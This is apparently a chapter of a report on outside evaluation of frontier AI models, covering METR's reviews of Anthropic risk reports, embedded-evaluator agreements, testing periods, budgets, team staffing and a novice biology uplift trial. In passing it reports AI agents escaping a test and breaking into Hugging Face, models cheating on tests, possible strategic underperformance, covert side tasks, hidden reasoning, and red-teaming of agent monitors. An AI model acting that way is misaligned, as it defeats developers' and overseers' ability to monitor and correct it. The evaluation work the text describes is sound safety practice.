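How reassuring interviews are depends on how many of the relevant staff would know if an answer were false and would say so. If half would, one interview misses the problem half the time and five interviews miss it 3% of the time. If only one in ten would, evaluators need 29 interviews for a 95% chance of finding out. These figures assume that the interviewees are a random sample, which volunteers are not. As a precaution that doesn't depend on sampling, METR also asked Anthropic to let its employees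 read the answers, so that anyone who knew better could object.

Anthropic gave METR estimates of how much more "effective compute" it had used to train Opus 4 than an earlier model. Effective compute counts improvements in algorithms as well as the amount of computation, and a small increase would be a reason not to expect a dramatic jump in ability. METR could not directly verify the estimates and had to rely on Anthropic for them. The estimates were also among the few redacted details that METR considered material to its assessment, so the public had to rely on METR's account of them.

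When evaluators report a conclusion that depends on an attestation, they should say that it holds only if the attestation is true. None of these checks would stop a developer determined to mislead its reviewers.

### The reviews of 2026

METR had a more settled procedure by March 2026, when it published its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), on Claude Opus 4.6. It received a copy of the report that included the five passages Anthropic had redacted from the public version, along with a draft of the internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions.

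Some of Anthropic's answers to METR could not have come from any test of the model. Anthropic had scanned its reinforcement learning tasks for incentives to seek power, and it told METR that the scan had failed on 4% of them. Anthropic staff then checked that the unscanned tasks looked no worse than the rest, which largely settled METR's concern. Anthropic also disclosed methodological problems in an experiment on whether the model could carry out a suspicious side task without attracting attention, which meant that Opus 4.6 was probably less skilled at this than Anthropic had reported. METR became slightly less worried about the model but slightly more worried that other experiments in the report contained undetected errors.

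METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low but not negligible, though it had two main objections to the argument. Anthropic's alignment tests relied on artificial scenarios that the model could probably recognise, and Anthropic hadn't studied closely how this affected the model's behaviour. The report also offered very little evidence of an upper limit on what the model could do by itself, relying mainly on a survey of 16 employees. In their final answers, none of them believed that better scaffolding and tools could turn the model into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. Five had first answered that this was likely or already possible, and they changed their answers after Anthropic followed up with them. METR thought the follow-up might have pressured them.

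METR added that it was more confident in its conclusion because Opus 4.6 had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. An evaluator advising on whether to release a model doesn't have that kind of evidence.

In May METR was harsher about a separate document, Anthropic's general risk report of February 2026, which has a section on the danger of AI systems automating AI research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. Here too Anthropic had cited a staff survey, and METR thought little could be learned from the results about the overall risk. The sample was small, the questions were coarse and the framing was poor, and METR's earlier research had shown that people struggle to give calibrated answers to such questions. A reviewer with access to documents can find that a conclusion lacks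 support without having to show that it is false.

Reviewers have since divided the work by subject. For Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, METR reviewed the section on misalignment in high-stakes settings on 20 October and the section on automated research on 5 November. The chapter on chemical and biological weapons, which matters most for dual-use evaluation, went to SecureBio.

### Who can stop publication

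A reviewer who has seen confidential material usually has to show the developer the review before anyone else. The developer's power over the review varies widely. In the 2025 review, METR had an informal understanding that Anthropic would check only for leaks of confidential information, and Anthropic changed nothing. In March 2026 Anthropic had a general right to veto publication, but METR only had to reword one minor point. In June OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's account of its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

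A developer's power to veto publication limits what readers can infer, even if the developer never uses it. Published reviews may be entirely honest, but when no review appears, readers can't tell whether none took place, it is late, or the developer blocked it. Anthropic reduced this problem in March by letting METR say publicly, throughout the process, that a review was under way, so a veto would have been conspicuous. It's harder to know whether a reviewer softens its criticism because it expects to need approval.

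Redaction is a narrower power, and a reviewer can partly make up for it by describing its effect. METR assessed Anthropic's redactions by their scope, the reasons given, the balance between the company's interests and the public's, and whether the hidden text mattered to METR's disagreements. The last criterion is the most useful to an outsider. In March METR said the redacted information had not greatly influenced its conclusions, so a reader who trusts METR loses little by not seeing it.

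### METR inside Anthropic

Reviewers who work from documents see only what the developer chose to write down and what they themselves thought to ask for. An embedded evaluator is an outsider who works inside the developer, with access to some of its internal systems and staff. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (September 2026) argued for this arrangement after OpenAI's agents escaped from a test in July and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Apollo argued that tests of the final checkpoint could not have caught the problem, which arose much earlier in development. Models can also do harm while only the developer's staff are using them, and many risks depend on the company's monitoring and procedures as much as on the model.

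Extensive access doesn't guarantee that evaluators will understand what they find. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), the three outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack spent six days on site in total. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than that of human researchers.

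Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access". Anthropic says it can't publish all the evidence behind its safety decisions, because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Instead, evaluators will see the evidence and publish their conclusions. The company wants evaluators who hold no equity in it and don't depend on it financially.

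Reuters reported that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and access to roughly the same internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents or the company's practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR can question these redactions publicly without revealing the redacted content.

Reuters lists customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture as off limits to METR. An earlier version of the story, CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, lists the same categories, with only "certain" details of architecture, as grounds for redaction, which suggests that METR can see them but not publish them. Access to the architecture matters because one item on METR's 2025 checklist was that the model didn't do an especially large amount of computation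 between one visible token and the next, since it could use that computation to reason without leaving a written trace. If METR can't see the architecture, it will still need Anthropic's attestation on this point, even if its staff work in Anthropic's office.

Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for evaluators:

- In the first tier, evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish.
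- In the second, they get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge in public.
- In the third, they have employee-like access, with publication rights similar to those in the second.

METR is in the third tier and SecureBio is in the first, so the evaluators checking Anthropic's case on chemical and biological weapons need the company's permission to publish, while those checking its case on sabotage do not. Caution may be reasonable because a review of biological risks could contain hazardous details, but that would justify redacting the details, which the second tier already allows. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and broader publication rights after the current review. Its other partnerships, including the one with Accenture, are also at an early stage and more limited than METR's.

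The terms followed hard bargaining. Reuters had reported earlier that week that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared exposing their trade secrets. One person familiar with the talks said that Anthropic had since become more open.

On 14 October, METR proposed its own terms, under which developers would allow private interviews with staff and timely publication of assessments, and would be open about redactions and limits on access. Mother Jones reported that, for experiments on unreleased models, METR wanted evaluators ideally to have the same access to code and infrastructure, including training code, as an employee studying similar questions. This standard is more practical than "employee-like" access because employees' access varies with their jobs.

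### OpenAI's agreements with four evaluators

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce and Goodfire are research labs, and Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. The table compares the terms of these agreements with Anthropic's. It draws on the evaluators' and developers' announcements, Reuters, and thezvi, who quotes OpenAI's post at length. A dash marks a term missing from these sources.

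| Evaluator and developer | Scope | Duration | Access | Redaction | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | — | Internal systems roughly as for Anthropic's risk assessment teams | Narrowly defined, and METR can question it publicly | No approval needed |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August 2026 risk report | — | First tier | — | Anthropic must approve |
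| Apollo at OpenAI | Whether models subvert their developer's controls, and whether their reasoning would give them away | Four months | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, monitoring records, approved staff | Confidential information, including evidence for conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Two public reports |
| METR at OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | — | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | — | — |
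| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with about eight more intended in early 2027 | Selected models, tests and results, safety documents, approved staff | — | Nothing on models that only OpenAI uses |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Model internals during training runs | — | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | — | Findings as the work goes on, mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

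All four OpenAI assessments deal with alignment, or with safeguards during training and internal use. None covers whether a customer could get help with a weapon or a cyberattack, so even thorough and favourable reports would not answer the main questions of a misuse evaluation.

Apollo's terms are the most fully described. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research announced a team of six and called its right to explain the conditions and limits of its work an essential part of the agreement with OpenAI. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI may withhold information if sharing it is technically infeasible, would create a security risk or would expose intellectual property. OpenAI has agreed not to withhold anything merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can suggest employees to talk to, but OpenAI selects them.

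METR used attestations to obtain facts it couldn't check, but under this agreement Apollo needs them to publish some facts it has already heard. In the terms that thezvi quotes, Apollo can publish information from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was switched off for a week. Apollo can report this if it finds the gap in records it is allowed to see. Otherwise it has to ask OpenAI to confirm the fact. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can't report the shutdown, but it can tell readers that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits the conclusions.

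The rule has some merit, since an offhand remark can be mistaken and OpenAI would have no other chance to correct it. But it also lets OpenAI keep a true and important finding out of the report. Readers should therefore pay attention to any refusals that Apollo lists in its reports.

### Altman's pledge and the criticism

On 12 September, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". Many researchers think the November agreements fall well short of that, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, said that the assessors' access was very narrow, that only two of the four groups seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack. If an employee who isn't on the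 approved list approaches Apollo's team, the team has to tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

thezvi adds that none of the four groups will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which he considers an embedded evaluator's main job. He regards Goodfire's part as close to contract work. OpenAI itself acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment is less expansive than the broad survey of misalignment that METR had proposed in October.

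OpenAI says that each assessor gets what its evaluation needs, including some of the resources that OpenAI's own researchers use, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. It says its rules balance deep access against security, confidentiality and the independence of the assessments. It told Boise State Public Radio that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time, and that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list. It also presents the agreements as part of its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that AI companies signed in September.

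As Charnock and colleagues point out, other industries normally limit auditors to the access their task requires, and narrow access can be enough to support a narrow claim. METR can choose its own searches and experiments within the training run it has been given, so it could learn a lot about that run. But its access is not like that of an employee, who can ask colleagues questions without the company's lawyers or managers first drawing up a list. METR will also learn little about problems outside the agreed scope, and the Hugging Face attack was a kind of problem that OpenAI had not anticipated. Seven weeks before it signed, Apollo had called for access equivalent to an employee's, and it describes the pilot as a first step towards broader rights.

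### The dismissed researchers

Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, some of whom had worked closely with METR. The two sides disagree about why.

Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. In a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he said OpenAI had told him it was dismissing him for how he communicated with METR. He said it gave no details and put nothing in writing, and that talking to METR was his job. He believed the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni said OpenAI had accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations, which he took to imply that he had leaked intellectual property. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees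 question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reported that he denied sharing any. Wang said the message to remaining staff was that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups could be fired next.

OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three fired safety researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company also said the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside firm, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, but it did not publish the details. It said it remained committed to third-party evaluators and agreed with the recommendations in the researchers' open letter, which included continued work with outside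 researchers.

It isn't clear from the public statements who is right. OpenAI may have had a sound reason that it can't disclose, and the researchers may not know everything the company holds against them. In November all three described the new agreements as a retreat from Altman's pledge. Balesni said that in his last week at OpenAI he had seen outside auditors negotiating for small improvements in access, and asked colleagues why this was necessary after Altman's pledge.

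The dispute affects evaluators whichever account is true. Employees who have seen three colleagues lose their jobs after working with outsiders may say less in an interview, and an evaluator can't easily tell whether an employee knows of no problem or is afraid to mention one. Private interviews like those METR proposed would help somewhat. Agreeing in writing, before the work begins, what staff may tell evaluators would also help somewhat, because employees could then check whether they were allowed to answer a question.

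## Time, computing power and money

An evaluator with the right model and full documentation can still run out of time or money before getting meaningful results. Charnock and colleagues treat time as a third part of access, alongside the model and information about it. They say that evaluators given one to three weeks can often find only obvious vulnerabilities. A short test can therefore show that a danger exists, but failing to find one is weak evidence that there is none.

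### What each extra week is for

Evaluators spend the first days connecting the model to their software and running existing tests. Many failures at this stage are unrelated to the model's ability, such as when a task depends on a missing file or the scaffold cuts off long answers. With a second week, evaluators can read the transcripts, repair the broken tasks and run them again. After that, they can build a scaffold suited to the model, write new tasks about whatever looked worrying, and repeat runs to reduce statistical uncertainty. According to Charnock and colleagues, teams with three weeks or less usually lack the time to design or adapt tests, build their own scaffolds or rerun failed tests.

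More staff can't always make up for fewer days. Suppose a test needs 300 runs of ten hours each, and the developer's rate limit allows 20 at once. The runs will take 150 hours, or a little over six days, however many people are on the team. If the team then finds a fault in the scaffold, repeating the runs will take another six days.

UK AISI described three tiers of testing in 2024. Light, automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and a report. Standard tests, which add manual elicitation and some expert red-teaming, take one to two weeks. The most intensive tier takes several weeks and can include an uplift study, an experiment that measures how much better people do a task with the model than without it. In the institute's plan, worrying results in one tier trigger the next. A team that waits for each tier to finish could use up a month before the experts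 have done much, so booking them early probably makes sense if earlier models were already close to a dangerous level.

Evaluators can do much of the work before they get the model. UK AISI writes, reviews and approves its experiments in advance, along with a draft of the report and the kinds of headline claim it expects to make. Only the final prompts and tool settings have to wait until the model is available. This saves days during the testing window and makes it harder for a hurried team to decide what counts as worrying after it has seen the scores.

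### Testing periods in 2025 and 2026

Apollo Research and UK AISI had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025, according to Charnock and colleagues. METR had ten business days with Claude Opus 5.5 in 2026, a clear improvement. Diario TI's *Anthropic presenta Claude Opus 5.5* reported that METR found moderate progress over Claude Fable 5.1 and no sudden jump, but METR called the evaluation preliminary.

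SecureBio had much less time with GPT-6 Astra. It agreed on five business days with OpenAI and reduced the scope of its assessment, but got only four business days, according to NPR. The EU's Code of Practice considers 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release, and that he expects the problem to get worse. These are only a few cases, but they don't suggest that testing periods are steadily getting longer.

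Developers have practical reasons to keep evaluation periods short, since a long evaluation can delay a release and the developer has to assign staff to supervise it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the periods are short because the companies have all the bargaining power.

Evaluators tend to get more time when the work isn't tied to a release. In early 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal system for monitoring AI agents. Later that year another METR employee and one from Redwood Research, a non-profit that works on the risk of losing control of AI, did the same at OpenAI. Both exercises found new vulnerabilities, according to METR's *Updates*.

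### The cost of testing early

Evaluators can gain time by starting on an unfinished version of the model, but further training may change it before release. Charnock and colleagues warn that even within 20 business days the released model may become too different from the tested version. Testing an early checkpoint can underestimate or overestimate the released model's capabilities, since the early checkpoint was weaker for Mythos Preview but stronger for Mythos 5.2.

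Evaluators can limit the damage by doing most of the testing on an early version and then repeating part of it on the final one. UK AISI has considered this approach but regards how to define "sufficiently similar" versions as an open question. SecureBio received several checkpoints of GPT-5.6 Sol during its assessment. Its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gives results only for the checkpoint described to SecureBio as representative of the launch version, and for a variant of that checkpoint without refusals.

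The repeat test has to be large enough to detect a change. Suppose the early version succeeded in 30% of a large number of runs, and the evaluators have the resources for only 50 runs on the final version. They would need at least 22 successes to be reasonably sure that the rate had risen. They would get that many about 84% of the time if the true rate had risen to 50%, but only about a third of the time if it had risen to 40%.

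Early testing is less useful for safeguards, because a developer may still be adjusting its classifiers shortly before release. SecureBio tested the biology safeguards of GPT-5.6 Sol only after OpenAI had released the model to a limited set of organisations. The model refused 66% of high-risk prompts, while the best performers on that test refuse more than 90%. OpenAI could use this result when deciding on a wider release, but not when deciding on the limited one.

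Another option is to stop organising evaluations around releases. According to its *Progress Report March* (2026), METR got access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its first Frontier Risk Report. Such an assessment covers models the companies already use internally, and it doesn't have to fit into the days before a launch. However, it can't replace a test of the final product, which may have different safeguards.

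### Token and attempt budgets

Evaluators usually limit how many tokens a model may use in each run, and a low limit can make a capable model fail. If the model stops without completing the task while it still has tokens left, that is some evidence of inability, but a run cut off at the limit shows only that the model couldn't finish within it. Evaluators should report these two kinds of failure separately, and if many runs reach the limit, they should raise it and test again.

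The cost of an agent's run rises faster than its length because the model normally has to process the whole history again at each step. If the model's output and its tools' results add 1,000 tokens per step, the model has processed roughly 1,000 × n²/2 input tokens after n steps. A run of 200 steps would use about 20 million input tokens, although the transcript is only 200,000 tokens long.

Developers charge less for recently processed text that their servers have kept in a cache. Diario TI lists the prices for Claude Opus 5.5 as $4 per million input tokens, $20 per million output tokens and $0.20 per million tokens read from the cache. At these prices, the 200-step run costs about $82 without caching and about $7 with it, ignoring any fee for storing the text. Doubling the run to 400 steps triples the cost with caching, to about $21.

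A token limit is therefore ambiguous unless the evaluators say which tokens count. A limit of 10 million tokens ends the 200-step run at about step 141 if it includes text the model reprocesses, but the run never comes close to the limit if only new text counts.

Tests with a fixed token limit, such as those behind UK AISI's trend estimates for cyber tasks, can underestimate what a model could do with more tokens. For example, GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68 mathematics problems in Epoch AI's FrontierMath Erdős set under a fixed budget and reportedly 5 across all attempts, at a cost of more than $220,000. The fixed-budget result is fairer for comparing models, but the result across all attempts is more relevant to an attacker who can afford to keep trying, although it may still be too low.

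The threat model should therefore include the attacker's budget. If a run costs $21, a criminal group with $2,100 can make 100 attempts. At the earlier ratio of 58 failed test runs for each of the attacker's attempts, evaluators would need 5,800 runs, costing about $122,000, to rule out success by that group. This approach is infeasible against a state with millions of dollars, so evaluators have to rely on easier tasks, partial scores or deeper access to the model.

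### A worked budget

ARC Prize spent $19,000 and $26,000 on its two headline runs of GPT-6 Astra, which covered only computing. Safety evaluators also have to pay people.

Suppose the evaluators of Larch 2, the fictional model specified earlier, want to test it on 40 hacking tasks, each of which takes a skilled person four hours. They run each task ten times, at 400 steps a run, and make another 400 runs to choose settings and repeat tests that broke. Three people work for the full 20 business days of access, after spending a combined 40 days on preparation. The budget assumes that Larch 2 costs the same as Claude Opus 5.5, that a day of staff time costs $1,000, and that the people who do the same tasks to provide a human baseline earn $100 an hour.

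| Item | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Scored runs | 40 tasks × 10 runs × $21 | $8,400 |
| Practice runs and repeats | 400 runs × $21 | $8,400 |
| Preparation before access | 40 staff days | $40,000 |
| Reading transcripts | 400 × 30 minutes = 25 staff days | $25,000 |
| Other work during access | 35 staff days | $35,000 |
| Human baselines | 40 tasks × 3 people × 4 hours × $100 | $48,000 |
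| Total | | $164,800 |

Staff time accounts for about 61% of the total, human baselines for 29% and computing for 10%. A more expensive model wouldn't change this order. Futurum's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* lists Astra's prices as $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, two and a half times those of Opus 5.5. If the price of cached text rose in proportion, the runs would cost $42,000 on Astra.

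Caching matters more, because without it each run would cost about $323 and all 800 runs about $258,000, far more than all other expenses combined. Before asking for a larger grant, an evaluator should therefore check that the scaffold doesn't alter earlier parts of the conversation at each step, since such changes can prevent the servers from reusing the cached text.

Reading a transcript costs about three times as much as producing it, $62.50 against $21. With 300 runs per task, the 12,000 scored runs would cost $252,000 and reading their transcripts would take 750 staff days, so another model has to do most of the reading. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says that an AI review of GPT-5's reasoning found many cases of cheating and helped show that the model was unlikely to be strategically underperforming. People still need to check a sample because the reviewing model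 can miss things.

The preparation and human baselines, which the team can reuse, cost $88,000, more than half of the budget. Testing the next model with the same tasks would therefore cost about $77,000, as long as the tasks haven't leaked into its training data. But better models need longer tasks, which are expensive to baseline. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that only five of the 228 tasks in METR's suite are designed to take a person 16 hours or more. If three people each attempted 50 new 16-hour tasks at $100 an hour, their time would cost $240,000, even if nobody gave up halfway.

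An uplift study would cost more than the whole Larch 2 test. Suppose 20% of novices can complete a task with ordinary internet search, and the evaluators want to detect a rise to 40% among novices who also have the model. They need about 82 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level. If each participant works for 40 hours at $40 an hour, pay alone comes to about $262,000. A laboratory study would also need equipment and supervisors. UK AISI says such studies are too slow and demanding to cover every subject, and uses them partly to learn what score on a cheaper automated test should cause concern.

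### Who pays

Developers often let evaluators use their models for free. METR takes no money from AI companies and can't accept donations from employees of leading ones, but it does use free tokens from developers, which it describes as significant. In the Larch 2 budget, free tokens would save only $16,800. In a study with thousands of long runs, they could be the largest contribution, which gives evaluators a reason to stay on good terms with the companies they assess.

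METR depends on donations for nearly everything else. In November 2025 it was seeking about $5 million for each of its three main lines of work, according to METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025). By August 2026 it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, nearly five times the total it had sought for 2026, though the commitments may cover several years. Hiring now seems to constrain METR more than money does. Its chief executive, Beth Barnes, said it was struggling to hire enough researchers despite the money it had raised, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* Smaller organisations may still lack both money and staff.

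Governments run their own institutes and also pay other organizations for some of this work. UK AISI supports METR, which also has a small contract with the European AI Office. SecureBio belongs to a consortium that won a three-year European Commission contract to monitor how AI might widen access to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. SecureBio's share of the work includes custom evaluations and human baselines. Public contracts suit baselines particularly well, because a baseline is expensive to produce and useful for many models.

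Developers can also pay fees. SecureBio asks companies to cover the cost of some assessments and accepts no payment for others. It discloses which arrangement applied and refuses any funding that depends on the results. Fees have the advantage of growing with the number of models to test, whereas a grant stays the same if a developer releases three models instead of one.

### What to cut first

When money is short, evaluators should first drop tests that don't bear on the main threat model. If the threat is a criminal group breaking into company networks, they can drop the biology questions. The report will then cover fewer risks, but its findings about hacking will be no weaker. An uplift study is also an obvious candidate for cutting because it costs so much. Without one, evaluators can still report what the model does, but they have to guess how much it would help a novice.

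Human baselines can often come from earlier work or from expert estimates of how long a task takes. Using these sources makes it harder to compare a score with human performance, but it doesn't affect the finding that the model completed a task or the comparison with an earlier model.

The number of runs per task is the next thing to reduce if the aim is to measure an average success rate. Suppose Larch 2 has a 20% chance of success on half of the 40 tasks and a 60% chance on the rest. With ten runs per task, the standard error of its average score is 3.9 percentage points. Cutting to five runs raises it to 4.5 points and saves about $16,700, mostly in reading time. Keeping ten runs but halving the number of tasks raises it to 5.5 points, and saves no more if the baselines already exist. Evaluators who want to show that the model almost never succeeds still need many runs, since that is the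 only way to catch a rare success.

Evaluators can also read fewer transcripts if they choose them well. They should read every success, in case the model cheated, and a random sample of the failures. If a broken tool caused 10% of the failures, a sample of 60 would almost certainly include at least one of them. If it caused 2%, the chance would be about 70%. For Larch 2, with 160 expected successes, evaluators would read 220 transcripts instead of 400 and save about $11,000.

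Evaluators short of resources should cut the work of drawing out the model's best performance last, at least when they want to claim that a capability is absent. A generic scaffold hid nearly two-thirds of GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3, and no confidence interval would have revealed the error. This work is tempting to cut because the results look just as complete without it. A team that lacks the resources for it can still report any dangerous abilities it finds, but should not claim that the others are absent. SecureBio's policy is to say in its public report when its access was insufficient, and to explain how a short testing period probably affected its judgement of the risk.

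## Who has to be on the team

Apollo Research wants technical staff on every evaluation team, and also subject experts when the threat depends heavily on context, as with disinformation or chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In practice, each group covers several jobs, and a team that leaves out one of these jobs tends to make a predictable mistake.

### Roles and the mistakes they prevent

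Engineers run the model and its scaffold. Without them, a team counts a crashed tool or a cut-off answer as a failure of the model. Elicitation specialists look for the prompts, tools or training that produce the model's best performance. That takes a different skill from keeping runs valid, so a team with excellent engineers can still report a score far below what the model can do.

A statistician works out how many runs or participants are needed to support a claim, and decides how to analyze the results before anyone sees them. Without one, a team may mistake noise for a real change between two checkpoints, or count repeated runs of a single task as independent evidence.

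Experts in the hazard design the test, interpret the results and consider other explanations for them. They also help the team avoid measuring a proxy by mistake. Apollo gives the example of testing how violent language affects a model. Violent language usually carries negative sentiment too, so the test may measure the effect of sentiment unless it includes cases that separate the two. A similar problem arises in biology, where a question written in a virologist's vocabulary tests for help that a novice wouldn't know how to request.

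Different hazards require different experts. In cybersecurity, one person can often be both engineer and subject expert, and software can check whether an exploit worked. Biologists and chemists need hands-on laboratory experience, since a step that looks trivial on paper may be where most attempts fail. Testing for nuclear weapons risks has the added problem of secrecy. Scientific expertise also doesn't guarantee an understanding of attackers. Ee, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2024), in *Response to the NIST RFI on Auditing, Evaluating, and Red-Teaming AI Systems*, recommended realistic simulation of persistent, well-resourced adversaries. This requires someone who understands how such groups plan and what they can buy.

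Transcript readers catch copied answers, hidden refusals and broken tools. An engineer will notice a broken tool, but it may take a chemist to notice that a fluent answer skips the hard step. If two readers independently grade the same sample of transcripts, the team can see how much its results depend on the grader.

Security staff protect the test questions, the dangerous outputs and the team's access to unreleased models. Attackers already target evaluators. METR disclosed in 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its API keys for public models and later systematically probed its public infrastructure. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

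Legal and ethics reviewers check that the team's plans are lawful and that it treats human participants properly. They should also read the access agreement before anyone signs it, because a team that discovers a publication veto after testing has little left to bargain with.

On a small team, one person will hold several of these jobs. Whoever writes a test should not be the only judge of its results, because the writer is the least likely to see that a question is ambiguous.

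### Three staffings compared

How many of these people an evaluation needs depends on who operates the model and who decides whether it succeeded.

| | Automated cyber test | Expert red-teaming in biology | Uplift study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who operates the model | A scaffold | Biologists | Novices |
| Core staff | Engineers, an elicitation specialist, a security expert | Several biologists with laboratory experience, an engineer | Trial managers, laboratory staff, biologists, statisticians |
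| Who judges success | Software, with people checking transcripts | The biologists or their colleagues | Assessors who don't know which group a sample came from |
| Facilities | A sealed test network | Secure storage for prompts and answers | A working laboratory |
| Main outside review | Legal | Handling of hazardous information | Research ethics and biosafety |
| Typical error | A stolen answer counts as a pass | The expert supplies what the model left out | Too few people succeed to show a difference |

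Once the tasks exist, three or four people can run the cyber test and rerun it on the next model. Their subject expert works mainly at the start, choosing tasks that resemble a real attack, and at the end, judging what a pass means.

Red-teaming in biology depends much more on the individuals. An expert can follow up a vague answer with the right question and discard a wrong suggestion without noticing. Testing with experts therefore suits a threat model in which the attacker is a trained scientist, but overstates what a novice would get. Using several experts also makes it more likely that a dangerous answer is recognised. If each has a 40% chance of recognising a particular one, a single expert will probably miss it, while three working independently have a 78% chance that at least one spots it. Three experts from the same laboratory would be less useful because they would be less independent.

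Neither staffing can show what a novice would manage at a laboratory bench. For that, evaluators have to put novices in a laboratory.

### A trial with 153 novices

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, report the largest public trial of this kind. They recruited 153 people around Boston with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Everyone first had four hours of training in using language models. The researchers randomly assigned 76 participants to use the internet alone and 77 to also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers.

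Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants had 39 four-hour sessions to work alone on five tasks. Together, the tasks stood in for reverse genetics, which means building a virus from its known genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. The other two were pipetting accurately and measuring RNA. The organisers gave participants goals and an inventory that included irrelevant materials, but no protocols.

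Four of the 77 people with language models completed all three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%). The ratio of these rates is 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), so the data are compatible with anything from a large reduction in the success rate to more than a doubling.

People with language models did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The clearest difference was in cell culture, where 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without (P = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 79.7% succeeded with models and 62.5% without (P = 0.025). That last P-value needs some caution because Hong and colleagues didn't correct for testing several tasks. If the models didn't help at all, four independent tests would still produce at least one P-value below 0.05 about 19%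 of the time.

Because so few people finished the core sequence, the researchers later pooled all five tasks in a Bayesian model. They estimated that access to language models multiplied the chance of success on a typical reverse-genetics task by about 1.4. Given the data and the model's assumptions, the true ratio has a 95% probability of being between 0.74 and 2.62 (the 95% credible interval) and an 85.5% probability of being above 1.

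Partial progress more consistently favored the group with language models, which had the higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 steps tracked and succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner. Together these results suggest that the models of mid-2025 gave novices modest help. They are fairly good evidence against a very large effect, but the 5.2% and 6.6% do not show that the models had no effect.

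The trial was too small to answer its main question, although it was large by the standards of the field. The organisers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without language models and 40.4% with them. A trial would need about 320 people in each group, more than four times as many as this one had, for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from the actual 6.6% at the usual two-sided 5% level. Specialists and experienced forecasters had also been too optimistic, predicting 12% and 27%. The cloning and virus tasks proved harder than experts and pilot tests had suggested, and cell culture easier. A team planning an uplift study therefore needs a substantial pilot with novices, because its biologists may misjudge what beginners find difficult.

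In an uplift study, the participants also do the elicitation. In the cloning task, models often gave them wrong DNA sequences and reagents. Forty per cent of the group with models never uploaded an image to one, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Participants who used the models more did no better at cell culture, which suggests that access wasn't the only limit. More skilled users might have got more out of the same models.

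### What the trial needed

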